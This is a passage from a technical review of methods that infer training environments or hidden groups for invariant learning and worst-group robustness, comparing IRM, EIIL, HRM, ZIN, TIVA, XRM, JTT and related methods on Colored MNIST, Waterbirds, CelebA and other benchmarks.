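Process 1 describes Colored MNIST, with shape as $X_1$ and colour as $X_2$. Lin and colleagues built a second dataset, MCOLOR, from process 2, so that colour is the invariant feature and shape is spurious. In both test environments, the spurious feature agrees with the label 10% of the time. Only IRM received the environment labels, and the "ideal" model used only the invariant feature.

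| Method | Colored MNIST, training | Colored MNIST, test | MCOLOR, training | MCOLOR, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4% | 14.5% | 86.3% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | 72.5% | 67.2% | 74.0% | 17.8% |
| LfF | 76.7% | 21.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| IRM, true environments | 71.4% | 66.4% | 84.9% | 84.7% |
| Ideal | 75.2% | 72.1% | 85.0% | 85.0% |

EIIL scores 67.2% on Colored MNIST, where shape is the signal, and 17.8% on MCOLOR, where colour is the signal. In both datasets, colour is the better predictor in the pooled data, so EIIL's reference model relies on it. The resulting environments make colour look unreliable, which is correct for Colored MNIST but wrong for MCOLOR.

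For the three methods without environment labels, training accuracy varies by at most 1.5 points across the datasets, compared with 13.5 points for IRM. EIIL's failure on MCOLOR is therefore not an optimisation problem, and a user could not detect it from the training results.

### What the earlier methods assume

Each method described so far settles the ambiguity with an assumption about the spurious feature or about how networks learn it.

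| Method | Assumption |
|---|---|
| HRM and KerHRM | The label's relation to spurious features differs more between clusters than its relation to invariant ones |
| EIIL | The reference model relies mainly on the spurious feature |
| LfF and JTT | The first network learns the spurious feature more easily, so its difficulties or mistakes reveal the exceptions |
| XRM | Confident mistakes on held-out examples come from the spurious feature |
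| GEORGE | Hidden subclasses form separate clusters in a network's features |
| ProME | The spurious feature has the largest effect on the margin early in training |

Lin and colleagues identify the assumptions that HRM and EIIL rely on, and make a similar point about LfF and JTT. They argue that papers should state these assumptions openly because the pooled data don't guarantee that they hold, but they don't claim that the assumptions are unreasonable.

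Huang and colleagues developed EDNIL in direct response to this work. Its penalty on unequal losses preserves whatever the predictor has already learned, so EDNIL has to assume that the predictor has learned mostly the invariant feature. It must also fail on one of the two processes if it is given only the four pooled proportions.

### Dividing data by the label

Inferring environments from the labels adds a further risk, because the division itself can make an invariant feature look variant. By Bayes' rule, the relation between the invariant features and the label within an inferred environment $e$ is

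$$P(Y=y\mid\Phi^*,e)=P(Y=y\mid\Phi^*)\,\frac{P(e\mid\Phi^*,y)}{P(e\mid\Phi^*)}.$$

The relation stays the same only if the fraction equals 1, which means that among examples with the same invariant features, the label does not affect the chance of joining $e$.

On Colored MNIST, dividing the images by whether colour matches the label passes this test. Every image has an 85% chance of falling in the matching group, whatever its shape and label, so shape remains invariant. Dividing by label, or by whether shape matches the label, fails the test because, for a given shape, the chance of falling in a particular group is 0 or 1 depending on the label. Dividing by shape match fails even though both environments have equal numbers of each label, so balancing the labels is not enough to keep shape invariant.

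Lin and colleagues show in their Corollary 1 that an algorithm can use the label itself as the environment if it may choose any division based on the label, on the inputs and label together, or on the identity of each example. Knowing the environment then removes all uncertainty about the label, so every invariant feature that predicts the label imperfectly violates the invariance condition.

They count EIIL as an instance because it gives each example its own weight. But the corollary concerns which divisions a search could choose, and EIIL doesn't always choose harmful ones, as its result on Colored MNIST shows. However, only the reference model keeps it from choosing them.

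### When this problem reaches HRM

HRM also uses the label, because it draws each example's environment from probabilities that depend on the rejected features and the label. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues work out when this breaks invariance, so the derivation here is our own.

Suppose the data come from several sources, and we draw each example's environment from the true probability of each source given the example's features and label. The drawn environments then have the same joint distribution with the features and labels as the true sources do, so any feature that was invariant across the true sources is also invariant across the drawn environments, even though the draw used the label. If the draw uses only the rejected features and the label, as in HRM, this still holds if the invariant features give no further information about the source once those are known.

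In process 1, an image whose colour matches its label has a 47% chance of coming from the first environment, and one whose colour doesn't match has a 67% chance. Assigning images at random with these probabilities puts only about 51% of them in their true environment, barely better than chance. Yet, as in the true environments, colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one inferred environment and 90% in the other, and shape agrees 75% of the time in both.

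The result depends on using the right probabilities and drawing at random. Suppose shape still agrees with the label 75% of the time, but the chance that an image is red depends on its label and source as follows.

| Source | Red, given label 1 | Red, given label 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% |
| B | 60% | 10% |

The sources are equally large and have equal numbers of each label. HRM's formula multiplies each source's overall weight by how well that source's regression predicts the label. The formula ignores that red images are more common in source A. The next table shows how often the label is 1 when the shape suggests 1. It assumes that HRM has found the correct relation between colour and label in each source, and it uses probabilities of the two labels in place of HRM's normal distributions.

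| Assignment | Inferred environment A | Inferred environment B |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from the true probabilities | 75% | 75% |
| Most probable source under the true probabilities | 94% | 47% |
| Random draw from HRM's formula | 70% | 80% |
| Most probable source under HRM's formula | 0% | 100% |

Only the first assignment preserves the invariance of shape. With HRM's formula, the random draw moderately distorts this invariance. Choosing the most probable source puts every image with label 0 in A and every image with label 1 in B, which is the useless division by label.

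HRM's released code assigns each data point to the regression with the smallest error instead of drawing the assignment at random. In this example, that rule also divides the images by label. The next regressions then fit perfectly by predicting 0 for one cluster and 1 for the other, so the clusters stop changing.

Theorem 1 also applies to random draws. Process 1 and process 2 imply different probabilities for the sources, and HRM cannot determine from the pooled data which probabilities are true.

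### Inferring environments from an auxiliary variable

Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, therefore adds an auxiliary variable $Z$ for each example, such as the time or place of recording. A function $\rho(Z)$ divides each example among $K$ environments, with weights $\rho_k(z_i)$ that add up to 1. Since $\rho$ depends only on $Z$, it cannot copy the label unless the label can be inferred from $Z$.

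The predictor consists of a representation $\Phi$ and a shared classifier $\omega$. ZIN also gives each environment a classifier $\omega_k$ of its own and solves

$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K}\ R(\omega,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^K\bigl[R_k(\omega,\Phi)-R_k(\omega_k,\Phi)\bigr],$$

$$R_k(\omega,\Phi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\rho_k(z_i)\,\ell\bigl(f_\omega(\Phi(x_i)),y_i\bigr).$$

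The term in brackets is the amount by which an environment's own classifier outperforms the shared one. If the representation contains only invariant features, the best classifier is the same in every environment, so separate classifiers bring no gain. If it contains a spurious feature, separate classifiers can adapt to the way that feature's relation with the label changes between environments. The maximisation searches for the division into environments that makes the gain largest, and the minimisation searches for a representation that removes it.

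For process 1, suppose $Z$ is a recorded time that separates the two environments. Shape alone has a loss of 0.811 bits and no penalty. Shape and colour together have a loss of 0.511 bits and a penalty of only 0.0123 bits, because the environments are so similar. The objective therefore favours shape alone only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 24.

The experiments use a simpler procedure than the formula, replacing the separate classifiers with the squared gradient of each environment's loss, much as IRMv1 does. The procedure first trains an ERM predictor while optimising $\rho$ to find the division with the largest gradients, then fixes the division and trains the predictor with the penalty. Lin and colleagues criticise EIIL because its two stages cannot be optimised jointly, but their implementation also has two stages. The main practical difference is that ZIN's division can depend only on $Z$.

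### Two conditions on the auxiliary variable

ZIN comes with a guarantee if $Z$ satisfies two conditions. The first protects the invariant features $X_v$. For every function $\rho$,

$$H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v).$$

This holds if $Z$ gives no further information about the label once we know the invariant features. The second condition requires $Z$ to expose every spurious feature $X_s^k$. For each one there must be some division with

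$$H(Y\mid X_s^k)-H(Y\mid X_s^k,\rho(Z))\ge C>0.$$

By Theorem 2, the objective selects exactly the invariant features under these conditions and for a suitable $\lambda$. The theorem also requires that the classifier is flexible enough, that every feature contributes some unique information, and that adding another feature cannot cancel the penalty on a spurious one. The last assumption fails if the invariant features predict the label perfectly, because no classifier can then improve on them in any environment.

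Lin and colleagues also prove that both conditions are necessary for ZIN. If the first fails, ZIN discards an invariant feature, and if the second fails, it keeps a spurious one. Their main theorem covers selecting separate columns, as HRM does. They extend it to linear mixtures of the features but give no guarantee for neural networks that learn their own features.

A good auxiliary variable affects the label only through the invariant features, or has no connection with it. The time, coordinates and temperature at which a photograph was taken could qualify. A direct cause of the label is unsuitable because it still helps to predict the label after we know the other causes. An effect of the label is unsuitable for the same reason.

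A user has to judge whether a variable meets the first condition from knowledge of how the data arose, because the condition refers to the invariant features that ZIN is supposed to find. Lin and colleagues recommend including as many variables that meet it as possible, since each may expose another spurious feature.

One simulation tests different choices with an invariant feature that agrees with the label 80% of the time. Each example has two coordinates, and the spurious feature's relation to the label changes only along the second.

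| Input to the division | Mean test accuracy | Worst test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | 78.8% | 77.3% |
| First coordinate | 56.3% | 16.8% |
| Second coordinate | 78.8% | 77.2% |
| The features | 59.9% | 26.0% |
| The features and the label | 71.1% | 58.9% |

The first coordinate cannot reveal the spurious feature, and ZIN with this coordinate does no better than ERM, whose worst accuracy is 16.6%. An irrelevant coordinate does not reduce accuracy when the relevant one is also available. With the features and label as input, ZIN has almost the same accuracy as EIIL, which averages 71.0% and has a worst accuracy of 58.7%. This fits the claim in Corollary 1 that the two divisions have the same weakness.

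### Results on simulated classification

In the main simulation, the spurious feature's relation to the label changes halfway through the simulated period, and ZIN receives the time. The table gives the worst accuracy across four test environments, where the spurious feature agrees with the label in between 10% and 99.9% of examples.

| Spurious feature's agreement, first and second half | Invariant feature's agreement | ERM | EIIL | HRM | ZIN | IRM, true environments |
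|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9%, 70% | 90% | 57.3% | 16.8% | 50.0% | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| 99.9%, 80% | 90% | 42.0% | 46.7% | 50.0% | 82.9% | 83.3% |
| 99.9%, 90% | 90% | 23.4% | 53.8% | 50.0% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| 99.9%, 70% | 80% | 25.8% | 49.2% | 49.9% | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| 99.9%, 80% | 80% | 15.1% | 56.4% | 50.0% | 72.8% | 73.4% |
| 99.9%, 90% | 80% | 7.6% | 59.4% | 50.0% | 64.7% | 65.3% |

In every row, ZIN is within a point of IRM given the true environments. This is strong evidence that ZIN can recover environments from a suitable variable, although the simulation satisfies ZIN's conditions by design.

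EIIL's results depend on how well each of the two features predicts the label. In the top row, the spurious feature agrees with the label about 85% of the time on average and the invariant feature 90% of the time. The reference model therefore probably relies more on the invariant feature, which EIIL then rejects. EIIL does best in the bottom row, where the spurious feature has the largest advantage.

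HRM scores about 50% in every environment, as would a model that always gave the same answer. Lin and colleagues conclude that HRM did not learn a useful model for this task, but they don't investigate why.

In a version with four regions, where the first two shared one relation and the last two shared another, ZIN's worst accuracy was 87.2%, compared with 82.2% for IRM with the true environments. ZIN had merged the regions that shared a relation, and Lin and colleagues suggest this made its division more useful than the true one. The number of environments had little effect on ZIN's results, especially from four upwards.

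### House prices, smiles and land cover

The real datasets are a harder test, because nobody knows whether the auxiliary variables satisfy the conditions. The table gives the worst squared error in the test periods for house prices, the worst test accuracy for CelebA, and the accuracy in Africa for land cover.

| Method | House prices (error) | CelebA (accuracy) | Land cover (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
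| ERM | 0.670 | 47.6% | 58.3% |
| EIIL | 1.391 | 50.5% | 64.8% |
| LfF | – | 44.4% | 61.7% |
| HRM | 0.572 | – | – |
| ZIN | 0.482 | 67.3% | 66.1% |
| IRM, supplied environments | 0.682 | 75.0% | – |
| Group DRO, supplied groups | 1.005 | 58.1% | – |

The house-price models were trained on houses built between 1900 and 1950 and tested on later ones, with prices normalised within each year of construction. HRM had a lower worst error than ERM and a slightly lower average error (0.462 against 0.476), so its failure in the simulation doesn't extend to every task. ZIN, which used the year of construction as its auxiliary variable, had an average error of 0.334. IRM's environments were five ten-year periods chosen by hand, which may explain why its worst error was no lower than ERM's.

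Lin and colleagues also gave EIIL and HRM the year as an extra input and reported that this did not help or even did harm. That is accurate for EIIL, but the results for HRM are mixed. Its average error fell to 0.422, while its worst error rose slightly to 0.587.

The CelebA task is to recognise smiling in data where smiling correlates with gender. ZIN did not receive gender, but could use up to seven other annotations, such as youth, blond hair and eyeglasses. Its worst accuracy was 47.6% with one annotation, 63.5% with four and 67.3% with all seven. This supports the advice to use many variables, but these variables still required someone to annotate the faces. One of the seven, "high cheekbones", is a questionable choice because a smile raises the cheeks, so the annotation would partly be an effect of the label.

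In the land cover task, the models classify satellite measurements into six types and are tested on a continent absent from training. ZIN reached 66.1% with location as the auxiliary variable and 62.5% with climate. Lin and colleagues say climate did worse because it helps to predict land cover directly, which violates the first condition. Without any auxiliary variable, EIIL came within 1.3 points of ZIN with location, so its reference model may have learned the right shortcut here.

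### Features that are independent of the label

An algorithm might be able to find a suitable auxiliary variable if one is already among the inputs. *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) proposes TIVA, which looks for features $u(X)$ that are statistically independent of the label, uses them to divide the data, and then applies ZIN's objective. A user can test for independence from the label without knowing the invariant features, which is not true of ZIN's first condition.

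The argument relies on a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects, and on two assumptions about it. The *Markov* assumption is that a variable is independent of everything except its effects once we know its direct causes. *Faithfulness* is the assumption that variables are independent only when the graph implies it, never because two influences cancel out. If a feature is independent of the label, faithfulness implies that it is not an effect of the label. The Markov assumption then implies that the feature gives no further information about the label once we know the invariant features, as ZIN requires.

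TIVA also requires that each spurious feature's relation to the label vary with the independent features. For example, a scanner's model might be unrelated to whether patients are ill but affect how illness changes the brightness of their images. Brightness would then be spurious, and the scanner model would be a good basis for dividing the data into environments.

These assumptions replace the auxiliary variable, so they don't contradict Theorem 1. The counterexample has only two features, both related to the label, so TIVA would have no suitable feature to select.

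One version of TIVA trains a label predictor with feature gates like HRM's, then uses the features whose gates have closed. A closed gate is imperfect evidence that a feature is independent of the label, because a gate can also close on a feature that duplicates another. The other version trains one network to produce features that help reconstruct the input but from which a second network cannot predict the label.

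The proof covers the selection of existing variables but not these learned features. In the counterexample, shape and colour agree in 67.5% of images for either label, so whether they agree is independent of the label. If we divide the images this way, shape is right 94% of the time when the two agree and 35% when they disagree, while colour is right 94% and 65% of the time. In Colored MNIST, this split would make shape, the invariant feature, look less reliable than colour, the spurious one.

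TIVA's results are better than this example might suggest, but uneven. On house prices, its worst error was 0.429 with selected features and 0.427 with learned ones, both lower than ZIN's. On land cover, both versions reached 68.3%, about two points above ZIN, though TIVA still received the location as an ordinary input. On CelebA, its worst accuracy was 60.3% with learned features but only 45.7% with selected ones, below ERM. In the time simulation, the version with selected features was within six points of ZIN in the top row of the earlier table, but reached only 34.8% in the bottom row, compared with 64.7% for ZIN.

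### An assumption about which correlation is stronger

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, studied the same question for graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms and bonds. They first proved their own impossibility result. If the invariant part of a graph disagrees with the label 20% of the time, and the spurious part disagrees 10% of the time in one environment and 30% in the other, both parts disagree 20% of the time in the pooled data, so a learner cannot tell from that data which part is invariant.

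They then make two assumptions. *Variation sufficiency* requires that each spurious part's relation to the label differ between at least two training environments. *Variation consistency* requires that the same part of the graph, invariant or spurious, have the stronger relation to the label in every environment. They say these assumptions resolve the counterexample of Lin and colleagues.

The two assumptions do not determine which process generated the data, because both processes satisfy them and produce the same pooled data. In process 1, colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, while shape agrees 75% of the time in both. In process 2, colour agrees 85% of the time in both environments, while shape agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Colour is therefore stronger than shape in every environment of both processes.

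The method GALA divides the training graphs by whether an assistant model classifies them correctly. Its main theorem relies on a third assumption, that the spurious parts of the graphs have nothing in common across this division once the label is known. This is close to EIIL's assumption that the first model's mistakes expose the spurious feature.

On artificial graphs where the spurious part agreed with the label 90% of the time and the invariant part 70%, GALA reached 72.5% accuracy and ERM 42.7%. GALA also did well when the invariant part agreed with the label more often than the spurious part, reaching 84.3% in one such test against 77.3% for ERM. But no two of the four tests used the same pair of percentages with the parts swapped. The paper's proof implies that no method could succeed on both tests in such a pair without further information.

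### What recorded environments add

When the source of each example is known, the two processes are easy to tell apart. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, compare the label's distribution given a set of features in each environment with its distribution in the pooled data. The two agree in every environment exactly when the set is invariant. Their method gives each candidate set of features $S$ a posterior probability proportional to

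$$\pi(S)\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{P(y_i\mid S_i)}{P^{e(i)}(y_i\mid S_i)},$$

where $\pi(S)$ is the prior probability, $S_i$ contains the values of those features for example $i$, $P$ is the pooled distribution and $P^{e(i)}$ is the distribution in the example's own environment. In process 1, shape has a ratio of 1 for every example. For colour, we can calculate that 1,000 examples typically shrink the product by a factor of about 20,000. Without the environment labels, no number of examples would be enough.

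The environments must still differ in ways that separate invariant predictors from spurious ones. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) requires that omitting a true invariant predictor breaks the invariance, that adding a spurious one introduces a relation that varies across environments, and that spurious predictors cannot exactly compensate for missing invariant ones.

Checks on inferred environments provide much weaker evidence than recorded sources. Cao and colleagues require an environment to share at least 0.05 nats of information with the inputs, because a penalty has nothing to act on otherwise. They also compare the environment's information about the label with its information about the model's prediction. All four of their datasets passed the 0.05-nat test. But on Colored MNIST, neither the useful division by colour match nor the harmful one by shape match shares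 any information with shape, colour or the label individually, so tests of one variable at a time cannot distinguish the two.

Finding the invariant direction may be computationally hard even when the environments are recorded. Zhou and colleagues construct data, from as few as two known environments, in which an exhaustive search would find this direction from a moderate number of examples. They prove that any fast algorithm that succeeded on these data would also solve a sparse-recovery problem they assume is hard. The result depends on that assumption and concerns specially constructed worst cases, so it does not show that typical datasets are this difficult.

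## Comparative tests and the problem of choosing settings

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduced a method and compared it with a few others. When larger comparisons run many methods under the same conditions, the advantages of the more elaborate ones often shrink. None of the comparisons in this section included HRM, so they are only indirect evidence about it. The main outside evidence on HRM is still the work of Lin and colleagues, in which it predicted house prices better than ERM but learned nothing useful in a simulated classification task.

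### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built DomainBed, a set of shared tests for methods that learn from several recorded environments and are then tested on a new one. They compared nine algorithms, including ERM, IRM and Group DRO, on seven image datasets, using each environment in turn as the test environment. They tried 20 random settings for each combination of algorithm and test environment and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

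They also compared three rules for choosing among the 20 settings.

1. Choose the setting with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training environments.
2. Leave out one training environment at a time, train on the others, and choose the setting with the highest average accuracy on the environments left out.
3. Choose the setting with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the test environment. This rule is only a reference point, because a user would not have such data.

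No algorithm's average accuracy exceeded ERM's by more than one point under any rule. But the choice of rule made a large difference on Colored MNIST. The accuracies below are averages over three test environments, so they can't be compared with the earlier ones.

| Data used to choose settings | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Training environments left out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
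| Test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

On Colored MNIST, IRM has a clear advantage only when settings are chosen using the test environment. Choosing them on data from the training environments favours models that rely on colour, because colour still predicts the label there. Holding out one of the two training environments leaves IRM only one to train on, so its penalty has no second environment to compare. When settings are chosen using the test environment, IRM averages 69.2% across all seven datasets and ERM 68.9%, but this lead comes from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, IRM's average is 1.8 points below ERM's.

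Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. This criticism also applies to HRM, whose penalty weight ranged from 0.1 to 1,000 across tasks.

Pezeshki and colleagues reran five of the DomainBed datasets for the 2024 version of the XRM paper. Average accuracy was 61.1% with ERM, 64.2% with CORAL and the recorded environments, and 62.8% with CORAL and XRM's environments. Much of the difference comes from DomainNet, where ERM scored 31.7%, compared with 41.2% in the original study. With the original figure, ERM's average would be 63.0%, slightly above the result for inferred environments. The two experiments may differ in other ways, but the comparison gives little reason to think that inferred environments have overturned the 2020 finding.

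### Simple balancing as a baseline

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) asked whether the usual worst-group benchmarks need elaborate methods. They compared ERM, JTT and Group DRO with two ways of balancing the data. Reweighting draws training examples so that every class, or every group, appears equally often, while subsampling cuts each class or group to the size of the smallest. The team ran 50 random settings five times each for every method and dataset.

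The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. We calculated the last column from the drops reported when settings are chosen by average validation accuracy.

| Method | Group labels in training | Settings chosen with group labels | Settings chosen without |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| JTT | No | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Class reweighting | No | 76.2% | 63.1% |
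| Class subsampling | No | 69.6% | 45.2% |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% | 65.6% |

JTT, the only method here that infers hidden groups, beat ERM by 0.6 points but did worse than reweighting the classes. The table also suggests that group labels are more useful for choosing settings than for training. ERM with labels only for validation scored 73.5%, while Group DRO with labels only for training scored 65.6%.

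Group subsampling keeps 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images, 56 from each group, yet it had the highest accuracy on that dataset (89.1%). Youbi Idrissi and colleagues take this as a sign that either the tasks are too easy or the reweighting methods make poor use of the remaining data. MultiNLI was the exception: Group DRO reached 78.0% and no other method exceeded 69.6%. The negation words that mislead models on this dataset appear in only about 7% of its sentence pairs, so a model has to learn other features, and group subsampling discards about 96% of the examples it could learn them from.

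Exact balance is not essential. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, calculated the accuracy of an ideal linear classifier for 117,649 different mixes of four groups. Accuracy averaged over the groups was 92.1% for the balanced mix and at least 91.8% for the best tenth of all mixes. They found a similar pattern when they trained networks on 343 mixes of each of four real or synthetic datasets.

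In one synthetic version of Waterbirds, Pan and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 36.6% by oversampling to equal group sizes and 54.1% by oversampling to a mix derived from their theory. Their undersampling results need checking, because they list an average over the groups (77.7%) below the accuracy of the worst group (83.7%), which is impossible. All of these experiments used known groups. The results are mildly encouraging for inferred groups, which will never balance the true groups exactly, but Pan and colleagues did not test inferred groups.

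### How group labels come back through tuning

EIIL and JTT are sensitive to how long the first model trains. Pezeshki and colleagues report that earlier discovery methods reach 79% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when the first model stops training at exactly the right point, and 68% otherwise. Researchers usually choose when to stop by training a final model for each of several stopping points and comparing the models' worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels.

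The next table gives the worst-group accuracies they collected, with and without group labels on the validation data.

| Method | Waterbirds, with / without | CelebA, with / without | MultiNLI, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% / 66.4% | 47.2% / 54.3% | 67.9% / 67.9% |
| LfF | 78.0% / 75.0% | 77.2% / 53.0% | 70.2% / 57.3% |
| EIIL | 78.7% / 64.5% | 77.8% / 41.7% | 70.0% / 64.7% |
| JTT | 86.7% / 71.2% | 81.1% / 48.3% | 72.6% / 65.1% |

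The figures come from several papers, which is probably why ERM does better on CelebA without validation labels than with them. Still, the discovery methods' drops in performance are too large and consistent to ignore. Without validation labels, all three do worse than ERM on CelebA and MultiNLI.

XRM avoids this dependence by counting changed labels, and it averages 80.4% over these three datasets and CivilComments. The paper's text describes JTT, at 58.9%, as the next best method without group labels, but its table includes BAM, which also does without them and averages 79.8%.

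Choosing settings without group labels still requires an assumption about which feature is spurious. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this on four versions of Colored MNIST. When shape was the invariant feature, XRM with Group DRO raised test accuracy from 37% to 71% where colour was the stronger predictor in training, and from 67% to 82% where shape was. When colour was the invariant feature, it lowered accuracy from 85% to 57% where colour was the stronger predictor, and from 75% to 40% where shape was. As in Lin and colleagues' counterexample, each version that XRM harms has the same pooled training data as one it helps, so users cannot tell from the count of changed labels whether XRM will help or harm.

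### Worst-class accuracy and uneven gains

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested 20 algorithms on 12 datasets from vision, language and healthcare, training more than 10,000 models. Choosing settings by the accuracy of the worst *class*, which needs no group labels, worked surprisingly well.

The rule can fail because high average accuracy on a class can hide poor accuracy on a small group within it, just as it can for a whole dataset. Blond men make up 5.7% of the blond people in CelebA's training data. If the validation data had the same mix, a model that recognised 95% of blond women and 40% of blond men would have an accuracy of about 92% on the blond class. The rule works better when the validation data contain a larger share of the rare group than the training data do, but someone has to know which group to add.

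Yang and colleagues also found that existing algorithms help with some types of subpopulation shift but not others, and that improving worst-group accuracy can worsen other measures. On CelebA, for example, the JTT settings with the highest worst-group accuracy had an average accuracy of 88.0%, compared with 95.6% for ERM.

Later results still vary across datasets. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) followed the same protocol to test a method that uses known groups. The method's worst-group accuracy was higher than ERM's by 22.1 points on Waterbirds and 28.8 on CelebA, but by only 4.1 on MetaShift.

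Even on one dataset, the room for improvement depends heavily on how researchers tune the baselines. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in five studies.

| Study | ERM | Group DRO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues | 72.6% | 91.4% | 18.8 points |
| Youbi Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 87.1% | 1.6 points |
| Yang and colleagues, as cited by Park and colleagues | 69.1% | 78.6% | 9.5 points |
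| Pezeshki and colleagues | 66.4% | 86.5% | 20.1 points |
| Jo and colleagues | 62.6% | 90.6% | 28.0 points |

A discovery method that scored 85% would look like a major advance over the ERM model in the last row but useless compared with the one in the second row. A score taken from another paper is therefore weak evidence unless the new experiment also reproduces that paper's ERM result.

### No, partial and full knowledge of the groups

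*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) compares methods at three levels of group knowledge. It introduces MARLA, which corrects an ERM model in four steps without forming any groups.

1. Train an ERM model on 80% of the training data and run it on the other 20%.
2. Weight each held-out example in proportion to $\exp(\gamma(1-p_i))$, where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label. With $\gamma=3$, an example with $p_i=0.1$ gets 11 times the weight of one with $p_i=0.9$.
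3. Find the $k$ directions in the model's feature space along which the weighted examples vary most.
4. Learn a correction to the classifier's output along those directions and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

The researchers chose settings by worst-class accuracy when they had no group knowledge, and by worst-group accuracy on validation data when they had full group knowledge. The table shows test accuracy for the worst group in both cases. "Balanced classifier" means an ERM network whose last layer they retrained with balanced classes.

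| Method | Waterbirds, none / full | CelebA, none / full | MultiNLI, none / full | CivilComments, none / full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% / 69.1% | 57.6% / 57.6% | 66.4% / 69.5% | 63.2% / 63.2% |
| Balanced classifier | 76.3% / 76.3% | 69.6% / 70.4% | 65.4% / 65.4% | 67.8% / 68.5% |
| JTT | 71.2% / 86.7% | 48.3% / 81.1% | 65.1% / 72.6% | 51.0% / 69.3% |
| MARLA | 90.1% / 90.7% | 82.8% / 85.0% | 69.7% / 69.6% | 71.6% / 72.9% |

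MARLA performs almost as well without the labels, while JTT loses between 7 and 33 points. JTT's results without group knowledge are identical to those in Pezeshki and colleagues' paper, so the two papers don't provide independent evidence. On three datasets, ERM's results are the same with and without the labels. Since Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that validation labels improved ERM by 15.6 points on average, the ERM models here may not have been tuned in the same way as the other methods.

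Two medical datasets show how much the choice of baseline matters. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, unequal classes seem to have caused most of ERM's low worst-group accuracy. Without group knowledge, ERM scored 41.7% and JTT 60.4%, but the balanced classifier reached 74.6%, close to MARLA's 75.3%. Comparing JTT only with ERM could therefore overstate the benefit of inferring groups. On GRACE, a registry of patients with acute coronary syndrome, ERM already scored 93.3%, and JTT reduced this to 67.2% without group knowledge and 90.2% with full knowledge.

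### Groups missing from the audit

The intermediate case, in which developers know some groups but not all, is probably the most common in practice. A proposition in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* shows that, for any division of a population into groups, there is at least one group whose omission means that either ERM is already an optimal solution for Group DRO on the remaining groups, or some optimal solution has a higher risk than ERM on the omitted group.

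Suppose, for example, that groups A, B and C make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data, and that two predictors are available.

| Predictor | Error on A | Error on B | Error on C | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 10% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 12% | 12% | 30% | 15.6% |

ERM selects predictor 1. Group DRO would also select it if all three groups were recorded, because its highest error is 20% and predictor 2's is 30%. If group C isn't recorded, the highest errors on the remaining groups are 20% for predictor 1 and 12% for predictor 2, so Group DRO selects predictor 2, which triples the error on C. Predictor 1 has the lowest average error, so any predictor that improves on it in one group must do worse in another, and the objective doesn't include the error on unrecorded groups. The proposition proves only that there is a group whose omission does harm, so omitting other groups may do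 no harm.

In the experiments with partial knowledge, the researchers revealed one attribute for choosing settings and measured accuracy over a larger set of groups. On CivilComments, they revealed one identity, such as Black or Muslim, and evaluated every identity group. Worst-group accuracy was 48.0% for ERM, about 58% for JTT, 61–63% for the balanced classifier, 63–67% for Group DRO, and 65–67% for MARLA. These figures are not directly comparable with the table above, where ERM scored 63.2% on this dataset. Incomplete labels still helped, but class balancing alone accounts for most of the improvement over ERM.

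An audit that uses inferred groups has the same problem. XRM can divide the validation data as well as the training data, but high accuracy on the resulting groups does not show whether the model is accurate on a subpopulation that XRM has split evenly between them.

### Refitting the last layer

Anyone with group labels for tuning can also use them to fit part of the model. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which served earlier as a baseline for ProME, starts from an ERM network and freezes everything except the last layer. If $z(x)$ is the vector of features that enters that layer, DFR fits new weights $W$ and offsets $b$ to a set $B$ in which every group has equal weight:

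$$\min_{W,b}\ \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\ell\bigl(Wz(x_i)+b,\ y_i\bigr).$$

This can work because a network that misclassifies waterbirds on land may still have features for both the bird and the background. Suppose an image of a waterbird on land has a bird feature of $+1$ and a background feature of $-1$, and a positive output means "waterbird". With weights of 1 and 2, the output is $-1$ and the network is wrong. In a balanced set the background does not predict the label, so refitting moves its weight towards zero. If that weight reaches zero and the bird weight stays at 1, the output for the same image is $+1$.

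Pezeshki and colleagues cite this result as an argument against methods that need group labels for tuning, since retraining the last layer on a small labelled set is enough to reach state-of-the-art worst-group accuracy. DFR also kept its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA when Pan and colleagues replaced the balanced set with an unbalanced one of the same size.

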